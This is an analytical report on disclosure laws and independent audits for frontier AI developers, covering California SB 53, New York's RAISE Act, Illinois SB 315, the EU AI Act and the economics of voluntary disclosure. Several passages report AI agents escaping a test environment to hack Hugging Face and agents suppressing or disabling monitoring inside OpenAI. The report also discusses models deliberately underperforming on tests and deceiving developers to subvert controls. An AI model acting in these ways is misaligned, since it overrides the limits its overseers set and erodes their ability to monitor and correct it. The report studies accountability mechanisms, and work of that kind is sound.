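# Company Disclosure and Independent Audits as Ways to Hold Frontier AI Developers to Account

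## Disclosure and audit: what each asks of a developer

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed since 2025 define a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. California and Illinois place the heaviest duties on "large" frontier developers, which also have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Only a handful of models exceeded the computing threshold when Illinois passed its law in July 2026, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, though analysts expected about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

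Lawmakers concerned about catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a weapon or carrying out a cyberattack that nobody ordered, have mostly turned to disclosure and audit rules. Under a disclosure rule, the developer publishes or reports information about its models and safety practices. Under an audit rule, an independent party uses non-public information to check the developer's claims, models or practices against stated criteria.

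### What outsiders cannot see

People outside the company can judge a model by using it and reading what the developer publishes, but the developer keeps almost all other information internal. The two main published documents are the safety framework, in which a developer explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk, and the system card, which it releases with a model to report tests, results and safeguards.

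*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) catalogues the records that an assessor might want: versions of the model with few safeguards, copies saved at different points in training, logs of who used how much computing power, test transcripts and scoring rubrics, the dashboards staff use to monitor the model in operation, board minutes, and the emails in which managers approved a release. Any of these can change an assessor's conclusions. How to interpret a test score, for example, depends on whether the developer tried hard to draw out the model's abilities or ran the test once with default settings, and a reader of the system card often cannot tell which it did.

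Internal use is the hardest part to observe, because a model can do damage before any customer uses it. In July 2026, OpenAI announced that an AI agent had escaped an isolated test environment and hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face. According to a later complaint from California's attorney general, OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. ChatGPT users had no way to notice this, and the public knows of it because OpenAI chose to report it.

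Publishing everything would be a poor way to close the gap. Details of how a safeguard works help people get round it, a full account of a biological threat partly explains how to create it, and logs contain customers' data. Much of the rest would mean little to people without the relevant training. Brundage and colleagues expect the gap to widen, because developers may keep their most dangerous models for internal use or for selected customers, and because models may learn to underperform on tests deliberately. Several of these researchers work for organisations that carry out or promote outside assessments, so they have an interest in the remedy they propose, but their description of the gap is sound whether or not one accepts that remedy.

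### Four links

Accountability requires four things: a claim specific enough to be wrong, evidence for the claim, a check of that evidence by someone other than the claimant, and a consequence if the claim fails. The consequence could be a fine, a court order, a lost contract or a delayed release.

Under a disclosure rule, the developer supplies the claim and part of the evidence. The rule also attaches a consequence to some failures, typically publishing nothing or publishing something false. Disclosure is useful because a company can be caught crossing its threshold for unacceptable risk only if it has written that threshold down. John Bailey argued in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, that mandatory transparency is the right place to start with a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

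Disclosure rules are weak on verification. *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), describes California's law as a bargain: companies hold most of the expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, while government bodies gain powers to verify their claims. Those bodies need staff and methods to use these powers, and the report concludes that California still has to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment. Without that capacity, the checking falls to journalists, academics and rival companies, who work from the published documents.

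An audit adds a check on the developer's claims, and it draws on more evidence because the auditor sees records that the public does not. If the auditor finds that a claim is false, there are consequences only if a regulator, a board, an insurer or a customer acts on the finding.

A developer can also face consequences without any prior check. On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. He accuses the company of making deceptive promises about safety and bases the case on public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The state sued after the harm had occurred and without knowing the full extent of the alleged violations. In the complaint, quoted in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*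 (2026), Bonta wrote that their true extent is "unknown due to OpenAI's lack of transparency and misrepresentations". OpenAI replied that it had published detailed technical and independent reports on the incident, and that every major AI lab faces the same problem. No court has yet weighed the allegations.

### One claim, followed through

Developers put statements such as "this model does not cross our threshold for biological risk" in system cards. A developer's safety framework might set that threshold at the ability to substantially help a novice make a biological weapon.

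Under disclosure alone, the developer publishes its claim and the threshold, and describes its tests in the system card as evidence. These tests might be question sets on laboratory work, probing by specialists, or a trial that compares novices who have the model with novices who do not. Readers get scores and a summary, but seldom the questions or the reasoning that connects a score to a real weapon. Brundage and colleagues found that neither companies nor evaluators typically publish substantive threat models, and that companies already withhold some details in this area on security grounds.

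When an outside scientist tries to check the claim, the released product refuses dangerous questions about biology, at least if its safeguards work. A refusal is evidence about the safeguards, not about the model's underlying knowledge, which is the subject of the claim. To measure that knowledge, a tester needs a version with the refusals removed, which the developer does not share. Outsiders are therefore mostly limited to checking whether the published account is consistent. The law may well penalize a false claim, but someone must first discover that it is false, through a leak, a whistleblower or an accident.

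An auditor would first make the claim more precise by asking which saved version of the model the developer tested and whether customers now use that version, since further training after the tests could make the results out of date. The auditor would then ask for the low-safeguard version, the raw transcripts, the scoring rules, a list of tests the developer ran but left out of the card, and the record of the meeting that approved the release. After receiving these, the auditor would rerun a sample of the tests, try harder prompts, compare the logs with the published numbers, and interview the people who made the decision.

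Testing a developer's claim can show that it holds, show that it fails, or be inconclusive. Inconclusive results may be common in biology, where a test in a chat window is very different from work in a laboratory. The developer decides how to word such a result under disclosure, while someone else does so under an audit. The finding then goes to whoever can act on it, and its effect depends on who that is.

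An auditor may miss something because the developer supplies the records. Brundage and colleagues call this the completeness problem, because an auditor who wants high confidence has to establish that the company has left out no relevant system, training run or decision. They therefore propose AI Assurance Levels, a four-step scale of how much confidence an audit's findings deserve.

### Who does the checking, and against what

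People in the field use "evaluation" and "audit" loosely, but the two differ. An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, whoever runs it. An audit checks whether a claim is true or a standard has been met. It may include evaluations, but it can also cover the company's security, decision-making and internal use of AI. For example, if a developer commissions a biology test from an outside laboratory, that test is an evaluation. The laboratory starts to audit when it also examines whether the developer acted on the result as it promised in its framework.

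Government inspection differs from disclosure and auditing because officials use legal powers to demand records or entry. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have tested models before release, and Brundage and colleagues credit them with finding safety issues that developers then fixed. Those tests were evaluations run in cooperation with the companies, not inspections. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public oversight to direct government audits. They argue that public agencies struggle to hire and keep specialists at the industry's pace, and that a single state auditor would concentrate power and could be used for political ends. They also concede that private auditing without public supervision can give the appearance of scrutiny without the substance. A regulator may still need to inspect a company that refuses an auditor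 something important.

The assessor's relation to the company matters as much as the method:

- In a self-assessment, the developer's own staff do the work. They know the most and have the most to lose from a bad result. Aviation offers the standard warning, since Brundage and colleagues trace part of the Boeing 737 MAX disasters to excessive self-certification.
- In an assessment by a contractor, an outside firm does the work on terms that the developer negotiates. The developer may decide the scope, the timing and what the public gets to read.
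- In an independent assessment, the assessor chooses the methods, controls the conclusions and has no financial stake in the answer.

The phrase "third-party testing" covers the last two, and companies have an incentive to let readers assume the better one. More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September 2026 asking developers to rely on assessors who have full editorial control and who disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. Few arrangements meet that description yet. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users and no auditing met their full definition.

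Audits also differ in the standard they apply. A compliance audit checks whether the developer did what the law or its own safety framework requires, while an adequacy review assesses whether the framework is good enough for the risk. A developer with a vague framework can easily pass a compliance audit because it promised little. In the biology example, a compliance auditor would confirm that the model fell below the threshold, but an adequacy reviewer could object that the threshold is too high. Making audits a legal requirement may encourage auditors to check only compliance. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told the same reporters that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy a legal requirement. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, holds that strong legal requirements prevent testing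 for show. Both could be right, depending on how much the law lets the company decide.

### From promises to statutes

The first commitments were voluntary. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promised the White House that they would have their models tested internally and externally before release and would report publicly on the models' capabilities and limitations. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreeing to publish safety frameworks, set thresholds for intolerable risk, and hold back a model if they could not keep its risk below those thresholds. These commitments produced claims and some evidence, but there was no regular outside check and no penalty for breaking them. Brundage and colleagues call compliance "uneven". They cite, among other reports, an April 2025 TechCrunch article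 about OpenAI releasing GPT-4.1 without a safety report. Because the commitments were voluntary, OpenAI could interpret them itself, and it said that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and needed no system card of its own.

State laws came next. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024 but signed Senate Bill 53 in September 2025, which requires companies to disclose their safety protocols and report critical incidents, according to Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026). New York followed in December 2025 with the RAISE Act. In July 2026, Illinois passed Senate Bill 315 and became the first state to require annual independent audits. That requirement takes effect on January 1, 2028, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. Newsom signed two more laws in September 2026, as reported in StateScoop's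 *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). They regulate auditors but do not require developers to hire one. Senate Bill 813 requires a state agency to convene working groups to write standards for auditors, and Assembly Bill 1405 creates a registry and bars unregistered firms from conducting AI audits, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

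In December 2026 the position is this:

| Law or bill | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Documentation, and risk assessment for the most capable models | In force since August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Disclosure and incident reporting | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Disclosure and incident reporting | Starts January 1, 2027 |
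| Illinois SB 315, first part | Ban on false statements; company disclosure statements | Starts January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315, main part | Safety frameworks, model reports, incident reports, annual audits | Starts January 1, 2028 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Standards and a registry for auditors | Signed; the state is still setting them up |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Incident reports and independent audits | Bill in Congress |

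No American developer is yet required by statute to undergo a frontier safety audit, and the audits that do take place are voluntary. That may change in California, where on November 18 Newsom released a four-person expert panel's recommendations to make independent testing mandatory. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the recommendations include state licences for auditors and the possibility that officials, rather than companies, would assign the work. The legislature has not yet enacted any of them.

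Congress could strengthen the state rules or limit them. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from placing new duties on developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. Its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, published an outline on November 19 that would preserve more protective state laws, but she had not released the full text (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes by December 1 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

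## What disclosure rules make companies publish

California's disclosure law, *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025), already binds the largest developers, and New York and Illinois have copied most of its wording. The law is short enough to follow from start to finish, using the example of an imaginary developer that earned $2 billion last year and has just begun to train a new model.

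### One release under SB 53

The law covers this company from the first day of training, even if it never releases the model, because the company intends to pass the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. That total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a company cannot stay under the threshold by splitting its training into stages. The revenue test is based on the previous calendar year and includes the revenue of affiliated companies. A start-up that passes $500 million in March therefore doesn't take on the heavier duties until the following January.

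Our developer is large, so it must publish a safety framework on its website, implement it and comply with it. The statute lists ten topics for the framework. Three concern the decision to release a model: how the company sets and tests the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what safeguards it then applies, and how it reviews both before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house. Six others cover the security of unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model, which a thief could copy), the response to safety incidents, internal governance, the use of outside assessors, national and international standards, and the rules for updating the framework. The last is risk from the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model evades the company's oversight.

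"Catastrophic risk" here means only a foreseeable and material risk that the model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. In that incident, the model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack, or a crime such as theft or extortion, with no meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes discrimination, a chatbot's effect on a suicidal user, and fraud spread over thousands of small cases, however serious they are.

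SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic but sets no thresholds, tests or safeguards of its own, so a modest approach is lawful if the company describes it. For instance, a company could write that it hires outside assessors when it sees a need. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, calls the provision on outside assessors "a self-described policy commitment rather than an affirmative audit mandate". A company that departs from its own framework breaks the law, which makes the framework enforceable but also gives the company's lawyers a reason to promise little.

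The developer can change its framework at any time. It must review the document at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The statute does not require it to publish before the change takes effect, so the developer could loosen a threshold, release a model under the new one and explain the change three weeks later. The report it publishes with the model would still have to summarize the assessment it made.

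That report is due on or before the day of release. Seven items in it are routine:

- the company's website
- a way for people to contact the company
- the release date
- the languages the model supports
- the kinds of output it produces
- its intended uses
- any general restrictions on use

A smaller frontier developer does not have to publish anything more. A large one must also publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the extent to which third-party evaluators took part, and any other steps it took to follow its framework. A system card containing this information satisfies the requirement, so a company that already published thorough cards needed no new document.

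The developer largely decides how much the summaries contain. SB 53 does not require details that system cards seldom include, such as the test questions. The developer must disclose how far outsiders were involved, but it is not separately required to publish what they concluded. A later version of the model needs a new report only if the developer has "substantially modified" it, and the developer sets the criteria for that in its own framework.

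SB 53 requires a public report when a developer deploys a model, which means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Lending the model to an outside evaluator does not count as deployment, and neither does use by the company's own staff. If a developer uses a finished model in-house for six months to write code and do research before releasing it to customers, the public gets no report on it during that time. The company sends California's Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster-response agency, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, but not the assessment itself. It does so every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses and communicates in writing. The summaries are exempt from the public-records law, and the office must limit access to staff with a specific need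 to know.

The company may redact the documents it publishes when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy permits, and it must keep the full text for five years. No official approves the redactions in advance, and the company does not have to send the state an unredacted copy, so the five-year rule mainly helps an investigator who already has grounds to ask for the full text.

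The ban on false statements covers more than the required documents, so a executive's remarks in an interview could violate it just as a system card could. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, and a large developer may not mislead anyone about whether it is following its framework. Statements are exempt if they were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. This protects a team that ran a careful test and got the wrong answer, but good faith alone does not excuse an unreasonable claim. Large developers that break these rules face fines of up to $1 million per violation.

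SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, who can reveal information that a company would not volunteer. A developer may not silence or punish employees who warn the attorney general or a federal authority, on reasonable grounds, of a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk or of a violation of the law. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees, such as an engineer on the product team, have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

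### What counts as a reportable incident

A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The official form covers the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the company was using the model internally. Members of the public can also file reports, but the office must review only those from developers.

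Individual reports are exempt from the public-records law. The public gets an anonymized summary once a year, with the first due on January 1, 2027, according to the California Office of Emergency Services' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

Four kinds of event qualify:

- Someone accesses, alters or steals the weights of a frontier model without authorization, and death or bodily injury results.
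- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.

The first item would not require a developer to report a theft of model weights until someone was hurt, even if a foreign intelligence service had copied the weights of the most capable model in the world. The statute's whistleblower chapter has a wider version of this item, which also covers a theft of weights that damages property, but that version does not apply to the duty to report.

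The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face triggered no mandatory report, according to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), a study of the resources that auditors need. The paper's explanation is that SB 53 covers only incidents defined around death, bodily injury, and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. It is easy to see why the attack did not count as any of the first three kinds of event. OpenAI's agents did escape, but a loss of control counts only if it injures or kills someone. An autonomous cyberattack counts as a catastrophic risk only on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

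The fourth kind is less clear than Goyal and colleagues suggest. They describe the exemption as covering behaviour in an evaluation, but the statute exempts only an evaluation designed to elicit the deception itself, and a test of hacking skill does not obviously qualify. A state lawyer could argue that an agent that breaks out of its test environment has subverted its developer's controls. The lawyer would still have to show that the agent used deception against OpenAI, rather than exploiting a technical flaw, and that the episode demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk. Both points are arguable, and the developer judges them first. The agents that suppressed monitoring alerts inside OpenAI, which the company described in October, seem to fit this part of the definition better. If OpenAI filed a report about them, the law would keep it confidential.

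Goyal and colleagues are probably right about the practical result. A developer in OpenAI's position could have concluded, with a respectable legal argument, that SB 53 did not require it to tell the state anything about the breach.

### How New York and Illinois differ

New York's legislature passed its own bill in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that lawmakers change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the bill would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". The amendments, which she signed in March 2026, aligned the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* with California's law, giving it the same thresholds, release report, grounds for redaction and four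 kinds of incident.

A large developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each of the ten framework topics, which leaves less room for a vague answer than California's "approaches". It must report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that one has, so it cannot gain time by putting off its own conclusion. The regulator must also agree to the schedule for internal-use summaries, while in California the company only has to notify the state of it.

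The larger difference between New York's act and California's is the regulator. New York's act creates a rule-writing office inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The office may consider requiring developers to report more, such as follow-up information after an incident or the frameworks themselves. It probably could not widen the act's definition of an incident by rule, but it could ask for much more information about the incidents that qualify. Large developers pay the office's costs between them. Every two years they also file a statement, which for a privately held company names everyone who owns 5 percent or more. The act has no counterpart to California's whistleblower chapter.

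The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) follows the same model. Developers must report an incident to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general within 72 hours of having facts that support a reasonable belief that it occurred. The ownership statement is annual. Large developers must also provide their risk summaries in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims", which should make it easier to compare companies or to notice when a claim changes between models. However, the format won't make a summary without numbers any easier to check. The Act's other addition is an annual audit.

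The Illinois act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and delays only the framework and the audit until 2028. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* summarizes many substantive duties as beginning in 2028, which could be misread as including the release reports and incident reports. The act sets no later date for those reports, so on a plain reading they begin in January 2027. Illinois would then require a large developer to summarize assessments "conducted pursuant to" a framework that the state does not yet require. The developer could use the framework it already publishes for California.

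New York and Illinois copied California's definition of an incident, so their shorter deadlines apply to the same small set of events. An attack like the one on Hugging Face would be no easier to classify as an incident under their laws than under California's.

### Europe and the voluntary scheme

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to disclose more to the regulator than to the public. It covers every provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, whatever the provider's revenue. Providers must keep technical documentation that covers the model's architecture, how they trained it, and the computing power and energy used in training. They must give this documentation to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, on request. Businesses that build products on the model get a shorter set of documents. Providers must also publish a summary of the training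 content and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk.

The Act presumes that a model poses that risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers of such models must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, secure it, and report serious incidents without undue delay. The Commission published a Code of Practice in July 2025 that sets out procedures for meeting these duties. Signing is voluntary, but providers that don't sign must demonstrate compliance another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

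Signatories give the AI Office their safety framework and, by the time of release, a report on the model. They may redact these documents only where national security law requires it. They publish summaries, with sensitive details removed, if publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. In California, a company can withhold the same details from everyone, including officials, unless an investigation compels it to disclose them.

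The Code also defines incidents more broadly. A first report is due within two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death, and fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment. A cybersecurity breach qualifies even without casualties. This category appears to fit the Hugging Face attack far better than anything in SB 53.

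The least demanding scheme comes from the G7, which agreed a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in 2023 as part of its Hiroshima Process. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization, opened a reporting framework for the code in February 2025. Companies that choose to take part answer a common questionnaire on subjects such as how they identify risks, secure their systems, manage incidents and label AI-generated content, and the OECD posts the answers online. The framework has no threshold for coverage, no incident deadline and no penalty. Because the questions are the same for everyone, readers can make some comparisons between companies from different countries, including firms too small for the American laws to cover, but a company can answer a question it dislikes in general terms.

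| Scheme | Who it covers | Documents | Who receives them | Incident deadline | What may be withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million revenue | Framework, release report, internal-use summaries | Public; emergency services office for internal-use summaries and incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | Trade secrets, security and similar grounds; developer must explain redactions |
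| New York RAISE Act | Same thresholds; models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Same, plus ownership statement every two years | Public; office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent | Same as California |
| Illinois SB 315 (disclosure) | Same thresholds | Same, with machine-readable summaries and annual ownership statement | Public; emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent | Same as California |
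| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | All general-purpose models; stricter duties above 10²⁵ operations | Technical documentation, training-content summary; framework and model report under the Code | Mainly the AI Office and business customers; summaries for the public | 2 to 15 days under the Code, by type of harm | Sensitive details in public versions; very little from the AI Office |
| OECD Hiroshima framework | Any organization that volunteers | Answers to a questionnaire | Public | None | Whatever the company leaves out |

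### Can a state compel this speech?

Companies object to laws of this kind on the legal grounds that disclosure destroys trade secrets and that the state may not force them to speak. The closest court test concerns a different California law, Assembly Bill 2013, which has required developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data since January 2026. According to Lawfare, the summary must include the approximate size of the datasets, how they serve the system's purpose, and whether they include copyrighted material, personal information or synthetic data. A company may give the size as a range.

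Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued to block the law. It argued that developers spend heavily on finding good training data, and that a competitor who learns where the data came from gets the benefit without the expense. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026) describes the company's January 2026 motion, in which xAI wrote that the law would "eviscerate" trade-secret protection. The company also argued that the law was unconstitutionally vague and took its property without compensation. Its free-speech claim rests on the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak as well as to silence them.

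In early March, federal district judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. He accepted that xAI had standing to sue, because California had not ruled out enforcing the law against it, but he found the property claim too abstract, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. To win on that claim, xAI had to show that the specific information it would have to publish was a trade secret. Any company that sues before it discloses faces the same difficulty, because it has to explain what is secret about a summary without revealing the secret.

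California replied on appeal that the law advances "an important governmental interest" in transparency, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. The law's supporters rely on a consumer protection rule that lets a state require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what they sell. IBTimes UK's *'Strains Credulity'* describes a brief in which the Center for Investigative Reporting, a non-profit news publisher, argued that the rule applies because developers have to publish neutral facts about their data, not opinions about AI.

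SB 53 is easier to defend than the data law on trade secrets, because it lets companies redact them. It may be harder to defend on free speech, because it requires companies to publish their assessments of catastrophic risk, which are contested judgements, while the data law covers facts such as the size of a dataset. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court now hearing xAI's case, sided with Musk's social network X against another California law, which made platforms report how they define and police hate speech and disinformation. The court thought the law probably compelled platforms to express opinions on controversial subjects. California could answer that SB 53 lets each developer choose its own thresholds and describe its own practices, and that reporting what a company tested and found is closer to fact than to opinion.

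The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on November 18, 2026. According to *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026), the judges appeared sceptical of the company and cited the court's recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) noted that they had published no decision by November 28. The data law remains in force. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law for now, so even if California wins, the district court would still have to decide the constitutional claims.

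## What published disclosures can establish

xAI went to court to avoid publishing a summary of its training data. Yet a well-known argument in economics implies that a company with good news about its product will publish it without being forced, and that its competitors will then have to follow. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each made the argument in 1981. If it held for frontier AI, disclosure laws would be unnecessary. It mostly doesn't, and the reasons help to explain how much outsiders can learn from the documents that companies publish.

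### Why silence should look like bad news

Suppose four developers, Alder, Birch, Cedar and Dogwood, sell similar models to banks. A bank that knew how safe each model was would pay $90 million a year for Alder's, $70 million for Birch's, $50 million for Cedar's and $20 million for Dogwood's. Each developer knows its own figure. The banks know the four figures but can't tell which belongs to which developer, so they offer each developer the average, $57.5 million.

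Alder loses the most from this arrangement, so it publishes proof of its quality and collects $90 million. The banks now know that the model of any developer that hasn't published is worth at most $70 million, and they cut their offer to the average of the remaining three. Birch then has a reason to publish, and once it does, Cedar has one too.

| Developers still silent | Price for a silent developer | Next to publish, and its new price |
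|---|---|---|
| All four | $57.5 million | Alder, $90 million |
| Birch, Cedar, Dogwood | $46.7 million | Birch, $70 million |
| Cedar, Dogwood | $35 million | Cedar, $50 million |
| Dogwood | $20 million | Nobody |

Dogwood gets $20 million whether it publishes or not, because the banks infer its quality from its silence. Economists call this process unravelling. It depends on buyers being able to verify what a seller publishes, and *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of the research, lists eight further assumptions. Two matter a great deal for AI: publishing must cost nothing, and buyers must draw the right conclusion from a seller's silence. Small changes to the example show what happens when an assumption fails.

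- If the banks can't verify claims, Dogwood can publish Alder's figure. Every developer then claims to be worth $90 million, the banks ignore them all, and the price goes back to $57.5 million. Alder has no way to prove that it is better.
- If three banks in four don't notice who has stayed silent and keep offering $57.5 million, Cedar can expect about $52 million by saying nothing, which beats the $50 million it would get by publishing. Cedar and Dogwood both keep quiet.
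- If publishing costs $25 million in lost secrets and legal exposure, Alder still gains from it. Birch does not, because it would keep $45 million instead of $46.7 million. Three developers of very different quality stay silent, and the banks can't tell them apart.

### Why frontier AI does not unravel

Frontier AI falls short on all three conditions. Verification is the hardest to meet, and it depends on the kind of claim.

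Few customers can make full use of what developers publish. The blogger thezvi noted in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 with a 212-page system card on the same day that OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, and that OpenAI provided far fewer words and benchmarks. A customer comparing the two would have to know which of the missing information mattered. Customers would also have to notice the companies that published nothing. For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) asked 23 companies to submit reports on their own transparency, and only seven did. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia declined, and one company said its team was too busy. In the theory, customers would have marked down all the companies that didn't submit reports, but probably few customers knew which companies those were.

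Publishing is also expensive, mainly because it can expose a company to lawsuits. Wan and colleagues point out that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data, and Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion. Companies also have more reason to publish capability results, which help sales, than risk results, which can help plaintiffs. Of the 13 companies that Wan and colleagues scored, 12 published capability evaluations of their main model, but only four had evaluated its risks before release and published the results with it. This roughly matches the version of the example with a $25 million cost, in which companies publish good news when the benefit covers the cost.

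The theory also assumes that sellers know the quality of what they sell. A developer learns how dangerous its model is by testing it, and may prefer not to find out. Dranove and Jin describe economic models in which a duty to disclose makes sellers collect less information. A drug company, for example, might run fewer studies of side effects if it had to publish them all. SB 53 creates some of the same incentive to test less, because it leaves the choice of tests largely to the company.

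The banks in the example pay for safety because they benefit from it. Most people who might die in an engineered epidemic are not customers of the developer whose model helped cause it, so they can't reward a safer company by paying more. Even the safest firm sometimes prefers not to disclose. Dranove and Jin cite cigarette makers, who were all reluctant to disclose long-term harm, including any whose cigarettes were less harmful, because the news would have put people off smoking altogether. This motive is probably weaker for AI companies, which talk about the dangers of their product far more freely than tobacco companies did.

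### Which claims an outsider can test

A system card contains some claims that any customer can test and others that nobody outside the company can. In its card for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI told users that they could choose which websites the coding agent may visit in each project. A sceptical user can check this with little effort by setting up a website, blocking it in the settings, giving the agent a task that requires it, and looking for visits in the site's log.

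If a developer claims that its model refuses to help with a certain kind of attack, one successful attempt to get that help disproves the claim, but even a thousand failed attempts don't prove it, because the next person may try something cleverer.

| Typical claim | What an outsider can do | What the result would settle |
|---|---|---|
| Users can limit the agent's internet access | Change the setting and watch what happens | Most of it, for the current version |
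| The model refuses dangerous requests | Try to get round the refusals | Can disprove the claim, cannot prove it |
| The model scored 80% on a benchmark | Rerun the test, if the questions, prompts and code are public | Whether the score is repeatable |
| The training data did not contain the test questions | Look for signs that the model has memorized answers | Little |
| Staff use the model internally under close monitoring | Nothing | Nothing |
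| The weights are secure against theft | Nothing lawful | Nothing |
| The model did not deceive its trainers | Nothing | Nothing |

Published benchmark scores are hard to verify. Wan and colleagues found that only two of the 13 companies, AI21 Labs and IBM, published the code and prompts needed to repeat their capability evaluations. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, so a high score could reflect memorised answers rather than ability. Customers who run their own tests use the version currently on sale, and it is difficult to know whether the company tested that same version when it has no published protocol for labelling versions, as was the case for Amazon, DeepSeek, Meta, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI.

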